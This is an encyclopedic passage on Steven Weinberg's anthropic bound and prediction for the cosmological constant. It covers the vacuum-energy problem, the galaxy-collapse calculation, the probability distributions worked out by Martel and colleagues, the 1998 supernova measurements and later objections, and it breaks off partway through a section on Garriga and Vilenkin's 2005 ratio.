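# Weinberg's anthropic prediction of the cosmological constant

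## The cosmological constant problem and Weinberg's bound, 1987 to 1989

Weinberg's anthropic prediction of the cosmological constant is an argument about why empty space contains so little energy. The American physicist Steven Weinberg published its first version in 1987, in *Anthropic Bound on the Cosmological Constant*. He supposed that the energy of empty space might vary between regions of a very large universe. Where it is too large, space expands so fast that matter never gathers into galaxies, and no observers exist. Observers can therefore exist only where the energy is below a certain limit, and Weinberg saw no reason to expect them to find it far below that limit. Physicists call such reasoning *anthropic*, although it applies to all observers, not only humans. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the energy is small but not zero, and the argument became the standard example of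 a prediction drawn from the fact that observers exist.

### Energy in empty space

The *vacuum energy density*, written ρ_V, is the energy per unit volume of space containing no matter or radiation. Einstein introduced an equivalent quantity without thinking of it as energy. He favoured a universe of constant size, since nobody had yet observed cosmic expansion, but his equations for gravity did not allow one. According to Physics Today (1989), he therefore added a term with an undetermined coefficient, the *cosmological constant* Λ, which acts as a repulsion when positive and can balance gravity. A constant vacuum energy density has exactly the same effect on the expansion as Einstein's term. Physicists add the two, and ρ_V below stands for the sum.

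When the universe doubles in linear size, the same matter fills eight times the volume, so its density falls to an eighth. Vacuum energy is a property of space itself, so its density ρ_V stays constant as space expands. Any positive ρ_V, however small, must therefore eventually exceed the density of matter. The expansion starts to accelerate at about that time, because in general relativity gravity depends on the density plus three times the pressure. The vacuum has a negative pressure equal in size to its density, so its sum is −2ρ_V. Matter of density ρ slows the expansion in proportion to ρ, the vacuum accelerates it in proportion to 2ρ_V, and the two effects balance when ρ = 2ρ_V.

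Quantum theory gives a reason to expect an enormous ρ_V. It treats each kind of particle as a field that can vibrate at every frequency, and each vibration has a little energy even in its lowest state. The sum of these energies grows without limit as higher frequencies are included, so physicists have to cut it off at some energy beyond which the theory may fail. In *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, Weinberg (1996) chose 100 GeV, which is about a hundred times the energy in a proton's mass and well within the range that physicists understood. In the units of particle physics, where an energy density is the fourth power of an energy, the sum is then roughly 10⁸ GeV⁴. Observations allow at most about 10⁻⁴⁸ GeV⁴, so the constant in Einstein's equations would have to cancel the quantum contribution to fifty-six decimal places.

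The mismatch grows to some 120 orders of magnitude if the theory holds up to the Planck energy of about 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become strong. Bousso (2007), in *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant*, gives the range as 60 to 120 and argues that unknown physics at extreme energies cannot remove the mismatch. Electrons alone, counted only up to 1 MeV, would contribute enough vacuum energy to curl the universe up to a size of about a million kilometres. Even if some mechanism had cancelled the vacuum energy at the start, it would not have stayed cancelled, because the fields settled into new states as the early universe cooled, and each change shifted the vacuum energy by dozens of orders of magnitude more than the limit now allows. This mismatch is the *cosmological constant problem*. Before 1998 many physicists hoped for an undiscovered principle that would make ρ_V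 exactly zero, but nobody had found one.

### Observer selection before Weinberg

Weinberg tried a different kind of answer, which has a precedent in a dispute about the age of the universe. In 1937 Paul Dirac pointed out that two very large numbers are similar in size. One is the ratio of the electric to the gravitational attraction between a proton and an electron, about 10³⁹. The other is the age of the universe divided by the time light takes to cross a subatomic particle. Dirac thought the match reflected a law of nature. Since the universe's age increases, he inferred that gravity must weaken over time for the two numbers to stay similar.

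Robert Dicke replied in 1961 that the two numbers match only during the era when physicists can exist. Life as we know it needs carbon and other heavy elements, which stars make and then scatter when they die, so physicists cannot exist until a generation of stars has died. They are also unlikely to exist long after most stars have burned out. A star's lifetime depends on the strength of gravity, and in subatomic units it is roughly Dirac's large number. Physicists at any time in cosmic history should therefore expect to see the coincidence, and gravity need not change over time to explain it. Dicke explained the coincidence by *observer selection*, the restriction of what anyone can observe to conditions in which observers exist.

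Dicke's argument needed only one universe, because a single universe passes through many ages. Selection can explain the value of ρ_V only if ρ_V takes many values. If it is the same everywhere and always, our existence shows that its value permits observers but doesn't make that value less surprising. Weinberg called any region, era or branch of the universe with its own value of ρ_V a *subuniverse*, and in his 1996 talk he named two sorts of theory that supply them. In some versions of inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe expanded very rapidly, the fields that fix the vacuum energy settle differently in different expanding regions. In some versions of quantum cosmology, the quantum state of the universe is a sum of terms with different values of ρ_V.

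Weinberg illustrated the point with an astronaut whom NASA sends to a randomly chosen planet without life-support equipment, and who finds the air breathable. If NASA sent only one astronaut, habitable planets are probably common. If it sent a million, a survivor can conclude little more than that such planets are probably not much rarer than one in a million, because only astronauts who landed on habitable planets are alive to consider the question.

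Others had applied anthropic selection to the cosmological constant before 1987. In *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, Bousso, Harnik and colleagues list among them Paul Davies and Stephen Unwin in 1982, Andrei Linde and Andrei Sakharov in 1984, Thomas Banks in 1985, and John Barrow and Frank Tipler in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Barrow and Tipler had derived a strict limit on negative values, and Weinberg added a calculation for positive ones.

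### When a lump of matter collapses

Galaxies grew from regions of the early universe that were slightly denser than average. Weinberg used the simplest model of such a region, a ball of pressureless matter, which James Peebles had used in 1967. By symmetry, matter spread evenly outside the ball exerts no net gravitational force on it, so the ball expands or contracts like a small universe of its own. Because the ball is denser than average, it behaves like a *closed* universe, so without vacuum energy, gravity would always stop its expansion and pull it back together.

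Let *a* be the radius of the ball and ρ its matter density, which falls as 1/*a*³. With *G* for Newton's constant, the speed of expansion obeys

(d*a*/d*t*)² = (8π*G*/3)(ρ + ρ_V)*a*² − *K*

where *K* is a positive constant that measures how far the ball's gravity outweighs its initial motion. As the ball grows, the term ρ*a*² shrinks and the term ρ_V*a*² increases, so their sum passes through a minimum. The minimum falls where ρ = 2ρ_V, the point at which pull and push balance, and there the sum equals 3ρ_V*a*². Expansion is slowest at this point. If *K* is large enough to bring the speed to zero by then, the ball turns round and collapses. If *K* is smaller, the ball coasts through its slow stretch, and afterwards the vacuum energy drives it apart for good.

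It remains to connect *K* with the lump one starts from. Take an early time at which the mean matter density of the universe is ρ̄ and the ball's fractional excess over it is δ, so that a δ of 0.01 means one percent denser than average. At that time *K* equals (8π*G*/3) × (5/3)δρ̄*a*². A share of δ comes from the extra matter, and the remaining two-thirds of δ from the slightly slower expansion that the extra matter has already caused. By the time of slowest expansion the ball's volume has grown by a factor of ρ̄/2ρ_V. Collapse therefore requires

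(5/3)δρ̄ ≥ 3ρ_V(ρ̄/2ρ_V)^(2/3)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (729ρ_V/500ρ̄)^(1/3).

Weinberg first assumed a ball of uniform density. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg later pointed out in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* that the condition holds for any spherical lump if δ stands for its average excess.

Cosmologists usually evaluate the condition at *recombination*, the time when electrons and protons first joined into atoms and the universe was about 1,100 times smaller than it is today. For a vacuum energy 2.3 times today's matter density, about the value astronomers now measure, a lump needs an excess of roughly 0.14 percent at that time. Because the required excess grows as the cube root of the vacuum energy, a vacuum energy 240 times larger raises it only about sixfold.

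### The bound

In 1987 nobody had measured the density variations at recombination, so Weinberg used galaxies as evidence of how strong the variations must have been. A galaxy's redshift *z* measures how much its light has stretched, along with the space it crosses, on its way to us. The universe has expanded by a factor of 1 + *z* since the light set out (Bouwens 2026, *How JWST is Revolutionizing Our View of Early Galaxy Formation*). When the light set out, the mean density of matter was therefore (1 + *z*)³ times its present value, ρ₀.

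In a universe without vacuum energy, a lump with excess δ finishes its collapse when the mean density has dropped to 500δ³ρ̄/243π². A positive ρ_V delays the collapse, so the density will be lower still. The largest vacuum energy that the same lump can withstand is, from the collapse condition, 500δ³ρ̄/729, which is π²/3 times the first quantity. If the earliest galaxies formed at redshift *z*, the bound follows:

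ρ_V ≤ (π²/3)(1 + *z*)³ρ₀.

For *z* = 4, the right-hand side is about 410 times the present matter density. The 1987 paper used a redshift of about 4.5, which gives 550. These were sensible choices at the time because, according to Bouwens, the most distant known objects lay near redshift 4. The most distant known galaxy is now MoM-z14, at redshift 14.44, which emitted the light we see about 300 million years after the Big Bang. Using its redshift raises the bound to roughly 12,100 times the present matter density. Even this is probably too low, since a galaxy starts to form before it becomes visible. Bouwens reports that the stars in such early galaxies had probably begun to form by redshift 17 or earlier, which would raise the bound to 19,000 or more.

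A galaxy at high redshift shows that the early universe contained lumps dense enough to survive a large vacuum energy. Each new redshift record therefore raises the *anthropic bound*, the largest vacuum energy density that still lets gravitationally bound objects form. In 1987 the bound was about 240 times the value astronomers have since measured, and with the galaxy MoM-z14 it is more than 5,000 times that value. This gap is still very small compared with the mismatch of 120 orders of magnitude between theory and observation.

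The bound is not tighter for two reasons. First, a positive ρ_V can exclude observers only by preventing bound objects from forming. Once a lump has collapsed, the vacuum energy hardly affects what happens inside it, so stars, planets and life can develop as they would have anyway. Second, the calculation uses no fact about the universe beyond what observers need. Bousso notes that astronomers in the 1980s already had stricter limits on ρ_V from the rate of expansion and the flatness of space. Weinberg could not use those limits for his purpose, because the existence of observers does not obviously depend on them.

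Negative values have a limit of their own. A negative ρ_V adds to the pull of gravity, so lumps collapse easily, but so does the whole subuniverse. If space is flat, the time from its beginning to its end is

*T* = (2π/3) × √(3/(8π*G*|ρ_V|))

and life has to arise within it. Bousso and colleagues summarise Weinberg's result as an allowed range for ρ_V from −1 to 550 times the present matter density. The lower figure is a round one. At −1 the formula gives a lifetime of about 50 billion years, and if observers need only 10 billion, ρ_V could go down to nearly −30. On either reckoning the negative side of the range is much shorter than the positive side, and most later work leaves it out.

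### What Weinberg expected to find

The bound excludes some values of ρ_V but does not favour any of those that remain. It would still hold if some unknown principle made ρ_V exactly zero. Weinberg's expectation about the size of ρ_V was a further claim, which a measurement could contradict. As Martel and colleagues restate the 1987 reasoning, there would be no observers if ρ_V were much larger than the density of matter when the earliest galaxies formed, and there seemed to be no reason for it to be much smaller. The second step assumes that subuniverses with ρ_V very close to zero are not especially common. In his 1989 review of the cosmological constant problem in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, Weinberg estimated that ρ_V should be 10 to 100 times the present matter density if observer selection explains why it is small.

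Later summaries tend to describe the prediction more favorably. Bousso describes it as a vacuum energy comparable to the present matter density or somewhat larger, yet the typical value he derives from the bound is about 200 times that density. The measured ratio of vacuum energy to matter density, about 2.3, is well under the bound and about a quarter of the lowest value in the range Weinberg gave in 1989.

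Weinberg noted in his 1987 abstract that a vacuum energy within one or two orders of magnitude of his bound would help with two known difficulties in astronomy. First, many theorists believed that space is flat, which requires a certain total density, but astronomers could find only a fraction of it in matter. Vacuum energy could make up the rest. Second, some stars seemed older than a universe made of matter alone, and a positive ρ_V makes the universe older for the same present rate of expansion. Weinberg's range was somewhat too high even for these purposes, since in a flat universe a vacuum energy 10 to 100 times the matter density leaves matter with between 9 percent and 1 percent of the total.

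The most awkward evidence came from counts of galaxies at different redshifts, which the astronomers Loh and Spillar published in 1986. A positive vacuum energy affects how the universe expands in a way that increases the volume of space between two redshifts, and so the number of galaxies expected there. Loh concluded from the counts that ρ_V was only about a tenth of the matter density, with an uncertainty that included zero. Weinberg had written in his 1987 abstract that if galaxy counts ruled out values near the bound, "anthropic considerations do not explain the smallness of the cosmological constant", and in his 1989 review he drew the same conclusion from Loh's figure, provided it was right. This was reasonable, because if every positive value up to 550 times the matter density were equally likely, an observer would find a tenth of the matter density or less in only about one case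 in 5,500.

The counts were weak evidence. In *The Cosmological Constant and Galaxy Formation*, an early response to Weinberg's paper, Durrer and Straumann explain that Loh and Spillar had assumed the spread of galaxy luminosities stays constant. If galaxies were brighter or fainter when they were young, a survey detects more or fewer of them at a distance for reasons unrelated to the volume of space. In 1988 Bahcall and Tremaine reanalysed the data with a plausible model of galaxy evolution, and the limit on ρ_V became much looser. Given the uncertainties, Durrer and Straumann judged that no astronomical data then contradicted even a vacuum energy a hundred times the matter density.

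Durrer and Straumann then derived a tighter limit. Vacuum energy slows the growth of density variations, so a universe with both a large ρ_V and the galaxies we see must have started with stronger variations. These would have left stronger marks in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation that has travelled freely since recombination, but observers had so far found only upper limits on such marks. Assuming flat space and cold dark matter, the leading model of galaxy formation, they calculated that vacuum energy could supply at most about 70 percent of the total density. This limit, which almost exactly matches the value astronomers announced in 1998, is between two and three times the density of matter. They concluded that no anthropic principle could explain a limit so far below Weinberg's.

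## From a bound to a probability distribution, 1995 to 2000

Durrer and Straumann had compared the limit from astronomy with the largest vacuum energy that allows any galaxies to form, but few observers would measure a value near that maximum. When ρ_V is just below the anthropic bound, only the rarest and densest lumps collapse in time, and almost all matter remains thinly spread gas. When ρ_V is lower, much more of the matter ends up in galaxies, so there are presumably many more observers. In the mid-1990s several cosmologists therefore began to calculate which value a typical observer would measure.

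By then the bound was useless as an estimate because it was far above the observational upper limit of about three times the present matter density. In his 1996 talk, Weinberg expected a typical observer to find a value close to the matter density at the time when galaxies were growing fastest, which may have been long after the first galaxies formed.

### The principle of mediocrity

In 1995 Alexander Vilenkin, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, proposed that we think of our civilisation as one picked at random from all the civilisations in all universes. He called this typicality assumption the *principle of mediocrity*. In *Open universes, inflation, and the anthropic principle* (1998) he described it as an extension of the Copernican principle, from our position in space not being special to the cosmological parameters we measure not being special either.

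On this assumption, the probability of observing some set of constants is proportional to how often universes with those constants arise times the number of civilisations each produces in its whole history. Vilenkin made only a rough estimate for ρ_V. Lumps of matter stop growing at about the time the vacuum energy density overtakes the matter density. If most giant galaxies form by redshift 1, when matter was 2³ = 8 times denser than today, most of them can still form with a ρ_V of up to about 8 times the present matter density. Values much nearer zero fill only a small part of this range, so Vilenkin expected a value near the upper end.

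In the same paper, Vilenkin predicted that galaxies had grown around *topological defects*, flaws such as long thin strings that fields may leave behind as the universe cools. Measurements of the microwave background later ruled out defects as the main seeds of galaxies. This failure counts little against the estimate of ρ_V, because the prediction came from a separate assumption that the universes that inflate most contain the most civilisations. Such inflation leaves density variations too weak to form galaxies without defects.

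### Efstathiou's galaxy count

George Efstathiou made a more detailed calculation, also in 1995. He used the cold dark matter model to work out how many galaxies about as bright as the Milky Way a subuniverse would contain at different values of ρ_V, and treated that number as a measure of the probability of observing each value. According to Weinberg, the number fell to a tenth when ρ_V reached seven to nine times the present matter density. A typical value would then be no higher than that, which observations still allowed.

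The most serious error was in the test for when a galaxy has formed. Cosmologists often calculate a lump's growth with a simplified theory that is accurate only while its excess density is small. They count the lump as collapsed once the calculated excess reaches a threshold. Efstathiou used a threshold that rose with ρ_V, up to 3.2 when matter makes up a tenth of the total density. Weinberg explained that the correct threshold always lies between 1.63 and 1.69. If the threshold is too high, galaxies appear to form too late, so even a modest ρ_V seems to prevent them. When Efstathiou corrected the threshold, the ρ_V at which the number of galaxies falls to a tenth roughly doubled.

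Efstathiou had also held the present microwave pattern fixed while he varied ρ_V. Subuniverses plausibly share the strength of the density variations at recombination, when any ρ_V that permits observers was still negligible. Astronomers have to infer that strength from the microwave background, and the inferred value depends on ρ_V in our own subuniverse. Weinberg thought Efstathiou's mistake had done little harm.

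In *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, Vilenkin objected to Efstathiou's method of counting the galaxies that exist at one time. He argued for counting every civilisation that ever arises, since some universes may recollapse while others are still expanding. He took Efstathiou's moment to be when a universe expands at today's rate. Martin Rees had told him that a count at that moment cannot explain a small ρ_V. In flat space the expansion rate fixes the total density, so a positive ρ_V could never exceed that total.

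Nine years later, in *Anthropic predictions* (2004), Vilenkin instead described the moment at which Efstathiou counted observers as the time when the microwave background has today's temperature. That choice sets no upper limit on ρ_V, so Rees's objection would not apply. The two methods still differ in their reference class, since Efstathiou's includes roughly the observers who have evolved by now and Vilenkin's also includes those still to come. But Levon Pogosian found that they give nearly identical distributions.

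### The formula and the flat prior

Martel and colleagues released their calculation in January 1997 and published it in 1998. They wrote the probability density for observing ρ_V as

*P*_obs(ρ_V) = *P*(ρ_V)*A*(ρ_V) / ∫*P*(ρ_V)*A*(ρ_V) dρ_V

where *P* is the prior and *A* is the average number of astronomers who measure ρ_V in a subuniverse with that value. The integral runs over all positive ρ_V and makes the probabilities add up to one. In an infinite subuniverse *A* is infinite, a difficulty that the three physicists said they had not thought through.

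Nobody knew the prior, *P*, but they argued that its shape hardly matters. Particle physics suggests that *P* changes appreciably only over enormous ranges of energy density, while observers exist only in a range many orders of magnitude narrower. *P* is therefore nearly constant where observers exist, and it cancels from the formula.

This reasoning fails if the prior has a peak or a dip at exactly zero. Martel and colleagues saw no reason for one, because ρ_V is a sum of unrelated contributions and nothing in known physics makes a total of zero special. They compared the prior with the distribution of temperatures in the Antarctic ice. Ice cannot be colder than absolute zero or warmer than its melting point, so the distribution must vanish at those limits. But there is no reason to expect a peak or a dip at 0 °F, which is special only on Fahrenheit's scale. Some theorists, including Stephen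 Hawking and Sidney Coleman, had argued that quantum cosmology produces a sharp peak at ρ_V = 0, which would solve the cosmological constant problem without appeal to observers. Others had disputed the derivation, and Martel and colleagues assumed that no such peak exists.

### From density variations to probabilities

With a flat prior, the probability of observing a given cosmological constant depends only on how many astronomers would exist at that value. Martel and colleagues took this number to be proportional to the *collapsed fraction*, the share of matter that ends up in bound objects large enough to count as galaxies. They kept all other constants at their observed values.

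In their model, each dense core sits inside a thinner shell, and the two together have average density. A core collapses if its excess δ satisfies Weinberg's condition, and it then pulls in part of the shell. The excesses at recombination follow a bell curve of width σ, the typical size of the density variations. Dividing both sides of the collapse condition by σ gives

δ/σ ≥ (1.46ρ_V/σ³ρ̄)^(1/3)

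where ρ̄ is the mean matter density at recombination. The ratio δ/σ has the same distribution whatever the size of σ, so the collapsed fraction depends only on ρ_V/σ³ρ̄. Every typical value of ρ_V is therefore a fixed multiple of σ³ρ̄, and doubling σ makes it eight times larger. The exact date of recombination makes no difference. While ρ_V is negligible, σ grows in proportion to the size of the universe and ρ̄ falls as the cube of that size, so σ³ρ̄ stays constant.

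The mean observed value is 3.0σ³ρ̄, and the median is about half the mean. Five percent of observers find less than 0.02 times the mean, and another five percent find more than 3.7 times the mean. The distribution is so broad that these limits differ by a factor of almost 190.

The result has a simple form if lumps are so far apart that each has unlimited surroundings to draw on, the case Weinberg had treated in 1996. The probability of observing less than α times the mean is then

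1 − exp(−1.21α^(2/3)).

For a tenth of the mean, α^(2/3) is 0.215, so the exponent is −0.26 and the probability is 23 percent. Martel and colleagues thought it more realistic to give dense and thin regions equal volumes, and for that case they calculated a probability of 18 percent numerically.

| ρ_V less than this multiple of the mean | Isolated lumps | Equal dense and thin volumes |
|---|---|---|
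| 0.01 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 69% |
| 4 | 95% | 96% |

The two cases differ mainly when ρ_V is small. An isolated lump can then keep pulling in matter almost indefinitely, which gives small values extra weight, whereas crowded lumps share a limited supply. The value astronomers later measured is in this low range, where the treatment of neighbouring lumps can change the probability by nearly a factor of two.

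Martel and colleagues wrote that if ρ_V turned out to be more than two orders of magnitude below the average, they would conclude that their anthropic arguments do not explain its smallness. By their figures, an observer has a 2.8 percent chance of finding a value that low. The explanation would have failed completely if the vacuum energy had been exactly zero. They wrote that finding a likely value would support the existence of other subuniverses, but that astronomy alone could not confirm that they exist, because we observe only one.

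### The smallest object that can form observers

To calculate σ³ρ̄, Martel and colleagues had to decide how small an object could be and still produce observers. Density varies more strongly on small scales, so including small objects raises σ and with it the expected ρ_V. An object with weak gravity may lose the heavy elements that dying stars scatter, and nobody knew how much mass is enough to keep them. Martel and colleagues therefore tried several sizes, from a globular cluster (a dense ball of perhaps a million stars) to a small group of galaxies.

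The strength of the variations also depended on ρ_V in our own subuniverse, as it had in Efstathiou's calculation. They therefore calculated the ρ_V we would have to measure for our subuniverse to lie at the median. With a Hubble constant of 70 km/s per megaparsec, close to modern measurements, this was 12.1 times the present matter density if the smallest suitable object is a globular cluster, 6.1 times if it is the bright inner part of a galaxy like the Milky Way, and 4.0 times if it is a small group of galaxies.

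These figures depend on our own ρ_V, so they are not the values a typical observer finds. If our ρ_V is smaller, the same microwave data imply stronger variations at recombination, and the median is much higher. From the evidence available in 1997, Martel and colleagues put our ρ_V at 0.01 to 0.04 times the mean for objects like the Milky Way. The chance of finding a value that low or lower is 3 to 9 percent. They therefore knew before the supernova results that our subuniverse probably lay well below the median.

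### The dispute over the flat prior

In *On likely values of the cosmological constant* (1999), Garriga and Vilenkin challenged the flat prior. They considered theories in which the vacuum energy is the potential energy *V*(φ) of a field φ. Quantum fluctuations during inflation leave φ at different values in different regions, and equal intervals of φ are equally likely. The prior for ρ_V is then proportional to 1/|*V*′(φ)|, where *V*′ is the slope of *V*. Where the slope is gentle, a wide range of φ gives almost the same energy, so more regions have that energy.

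The slope of the field's potential must be extremely gentle wherever observers exist, or the vacuum energy would change noticeably over time. The field may therefore have to change by a huge amount to move ρ_V across even the narrow range that permits observers, and the slope could vary over that range. One proposed example was a potential shaped like a tilted washboard, whose ripples make some values of ρ_V far more common than others.

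They also studied potentials proportional to φⁿ, which do make zero special because their minimum energy is exactly zero. For *n* = 2 the prior is proportional to 1/√ρ_V, which favours small values. Reweighting the probabilities of Martel and colleagues with this prior raises the chance of a value below 0.02 times their mean from 5 percent to roughly 30 percent. The prior can thus matter more than the details of how galaxies form. This better agreement requires some unknown mechanism to first cancel every other contribution to the vacuum energy.

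In *A Priori Probability Distribution of the Cosmological Constant* (2000), Weinberg replied that the prior is flat for several large classes of potentials. One class has the form *V*(φ) = *V*₁*f*(λφ), where *V*₁ is an energy density typical of particle physics and *f* is a function without very large or small numbers in it. A tiny λ makes the slope gentle by stretching the curve sideways. Observers exist only where *V* is a minute fraction of *V*₁. This part of the curve is too short to bend noticeably, so the prior changes by less than one part in 10⁵⁰ across it.

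Even the washboard potential gives a flat prior if a small λ makes the potential shallow. The prior can vary if the ripples have their normal width but only a tiny height, the case Garriga and Vilenkin had considered. Weinberg regarded such cases as exceptional. His reply makes the flat prior a reasonable default, but it cannot show that the prior is flat, because nobody knows what makes the vacuum energy vary, if it varies at all. In 2004 Vilenkin accepted that the prior is flat in a wide class of models, although less automatically than one might expect.

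### The supernova measurements of 1998

In 1998 two teams announced results from distant Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate. The supernovae were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if the expansion of the universe were slowing down. The simplest explanation was a vacuum energy about 2.3 times the present matter density. The result surprised most physicists. Preliminary supernova data from 1996 had pointed to a vacuum energy smaller than the matter density, but Martel and colleagues had set those data aside as unreliable.

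In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), the physicist Lee Smolin reports that Weinberg and his collaborators found a 5 or 12 percent chance of a cosmological constant as small as the measured value, depending on technical assumptions. Garriga and Vilenkin give 5 to 10 percent. In the distribution of Martel and colleagues, a chance of 5 to 12 percent means that the measured value is 8 to 25 times smaller than the median.

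In *Fine tunings and quark masses*, Donoghue (1999) called the new value reasonably typical of the range that allows galaxies. That description is generous, because the value is low enough to be mildly surprising, though not low enough to refute the argument. Garriga and Vilenkin were impressed that the probability was not negligible, since the measured value differs by many orders of magnitude from the value expected from particle physics.

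The discovery also raised the question of why we live in the short part of cosmic history when the vacuum energy and the matter density are similar. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, argued that anthropic reasoning may explain this coincidence as well as the small size of ρ_V. Garriga and Vilenkin reason that most observers live within the lifetime of a star, some 5 to 20 billion years, after their galaxy forms. Regions where the vacuum energy exceeds the matter density long before galaxies would form have no galaxies, and regions where this happens much later are rare because their ρ_V must be very close to zero. Most observers therefore live fairly near the time when the two densities are equal.

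### How far it was a prediction

*Naturalness* (2022), a review of fine-tuning problems in particle physics, attributes the influence of Weinberg's argument partly to its publication well before the decisive measurement. Few physicists were persuaded at the time. Savas Dimopoulos (2026), in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, recalls that Weinberg told him about the 1987 paper that October, and that he left thinking "the great man had lost his marbles". He now considers the outcome a striking success, but says it does not prove that other universes exist.

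Astronomers had meanwhile found independent reasons to expect a positive vacuum energy. *Evidence of Dark Energy Prior to its Discovery* (2024) quotes a proposal by Efstathiou and colleagues from the start of the 1990s that vacuum energy supplies as much as 80 percent of the total density. They argued that this would explain the large-scale clustering of galaxies and the smoothness of the microwave background. In 1995 Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt used several kinds of evidence, including the ages of old stars, to estimate the share at 65 percent, with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points. Vacuum energy would then be between 1.2 and 3 times the matter density, a range that includes the measured value.

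The estimates from data were thus more accurate than the anthropic ones. In 1989 Weinberg had expected a value 10 to 100 times the matter density, and in 1995 Vilenkin had expected about 8 times. Martel and colleagues knew and used Ostriker and Steinhardt's result, so their paper was largely a test of whether anthropic reasoning could accommodate a value that others had already proposed. Weinberg's earlier claim was riskier, because most particle physicists expected ρ_V to be exactly zero, and he argued that if observer selection explains its smallness, it should be large enough to detect. His argument also offered a possible explanation for the value, which the data available to Ostriker and Steinhardt could not provide.

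By the early 1990s Rafael Sorkin had also obtained the correct order of magnitude for the cosmological constant, Λ, using *causal set theory*, in which spacetime consists of discrete points. A region of spacetime with volume *N*, measured in the smallest units that quantum gravity is thought to allow, contains about *N* points, with a random variation of about √*N*. In quantum theory Λ and the volume of spacetime are related as a particle's momentum and position are, so an uncertainty of √*N* in the volume lets Λ fluctuate by about 1/√*N*. For the observable universe *N* is about 10²⁴⁴, which gives a Λ of about 10⁻¹²², close to the measured value in the same units. Unlike Weinberg's argument, Sorkin's does not involve subuniverses or observers, but it does not determine the sign of Λ, and it assumes without proof that Λ fluctuates around zero.

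## Objections since 2000: what varies between universes and which observers count

Martel and colleagues let only the vacuum energy density, ρ_V, vary between subuniverses and used the share of matter in galaxies as a stand-in for the number of observers. Most objections since 2000 concern one of these two choices. A large ρ_V may still allow observers if other quantities vary too, and the typical ρ_V may be completely different if observers are counted another way.

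### Stronger density variations

The *fluctuation amplitude* Q, the overall strength of the initial density variations, is about 10⁻⁵ in our universe. The anthropic bound and the typical ρ_V both grow as Q³, so a Q ten times larger raises both a thousandfold.

Tegmark and Rees (1997), in *Why is the CMB fluctuation level 10⁻⁵?*, described a loophole in the anthropic argument. In a universe with Q = 10⁻³ and a vacuum energy a million times the observational limit at the time, galaxies form after the universe has expanded only about tenfold since recombination. Each galaxy is alone in its observable region by the time the universe is 10 billion years old, but the argument about ρ_V does not rule out observers there. Excluding them would require a separate limit on Q.

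Tegmark and Rees therefore looked for such limits. Gas that falls into a lump heats up and must radiate this heat away before it can contract into stars. Its temperature is proportional to Q and its density to Q³. Below a Q of about 10⁻⁶, the gas is too cool and thin to radiate efficiently. The gravity of such lumps is also so weak that the first supernova might blow out all the gas, including the heavy elements that planets need. Above about 10⁻⁴, huge, dense galaxies form early, and passing stars disturb the orbits of planets. At Q = 10⁻³, a star would pass within the Earth–Sun distance of a planet about once every 10 million years. Tegmark and Rees considered the upper limit less certain than the lower one, partly because a fast-moving star disturbs a planet's orbit only slightly.

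Even if both limits are right, Q could be ten times larger in other universes than in ours, with a typical ρ_V a thousand times higher. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* cites a calculation by Graesser, Hsu, Jenkins and Wise in which the chance of a ρ_V as small as ours falls from around 10 percent when Q is fixed to about 1 in 10,000 when Q can vary.

### A cold big bang

Aguirre's *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments* (2001) changed several quantities at once, some by many orders of magnitude. Our universe has about two billion photons for every proton or neutron, which made the early universe hot. Aguirre's main example has only one. It also has a higher ratio of electrons and their neutrinos to protons and neutrons than our universe does, and Q is 10⁻⁸ or less. He counted a subuniverse as habitable if it produces Sun-like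 stars that contain elements such as carbon and oxygen and burn undisturbed for at least 5 billion years.

The early nuclear reactions in the cold big bang make about as large a share of heavy elements as the Sun contains, whereas those in a hot one make almost nothing heavier than helium. Planets can therefore form without an earlier generation of stars to supply those elements. With so little radiation to resist gravity, lumps of about 100 solar masses start to collapse within roughly a century of the Big Bang. They cool quickly and presumably break up into stars like the Sun.

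These stars form in clusters so crowded that close encounters would ruin the planetary system of any star that stayed. But encounters also speed up some stars enough to escape. At Q = 10⁻⁸ some stars escape before their planetary systems are ruined, and at much smaller Q the whole cluster disperses before close encounters become common. Aguirre acknowledged that the first lumps might not break up as he supposed, and that the discs in which planets form might not survive nearby supernovae.

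These stars form while matter is still extremely dense, so even a very large vacuum energy does not prevent it. Aguirre found that the bound on ρ_V rises by about 17 orders of magnitude. The small Q lowers the bound, but in Tegmark and Rees's estimate the bound also grows as the fourth power of the amount of matter per photon, which is far larger here. If the prior for ρ_V is flat, and cold and hot subuniverses are equally common, an observer is about 10¹⁷ times more likely to live in a cold one with a huge ρ_V than in one like ours.

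Aguirre also showed that the competing subuniverses could contain as many observers as ours even if habitable stars were very rare in them. Under one plausible prior, subuniverses with a Q of 0.01 and a ρ_V ten billion times larger than ours are 10¹⁶ times more common than ours. They would then contain as many observers if they had only one habitable star for every 10¹⁸ solar masses of ordinary matter.

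Smaller changes also loosen the bound. Hellerman and Walcher (2005), in *Dark Matter and The Anthropic Principle*, varied only the ratio of dark to ordinary matter. With twenty times more dark matter, a galaxy with as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way could form even if ρ_V were about 100,000 times larger.

Nobody knows which quantities vary, so such subuniverses may not exist. But a bound derived with all other quantities fixed does not apply to subuniverses where those quantities differ. Aguirre concluded that the anthropic explanation of ρ_V fails if cold subuniverses exist, unless they are many orders of magnitude rarer than hot ones.

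### Testing a ratio

Martel and colleagues had made a more limited claim, since their 5 to 12 percent applies only to observers who measure the same Q, number of photons and so on as we do. The existence of cold subuniverses does not affect what those observers find. Aguirre replied that a conditional probability of this kind explains ρ_V only if the other constants also have values that typical observers would find. Otherwise the explanation relies on another unexplained coincidence.

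In 2005 Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe*, proposed a prediction that still works if Q varies. They considered the ratio

*y* = ρ_V/(ρ_mσ³)

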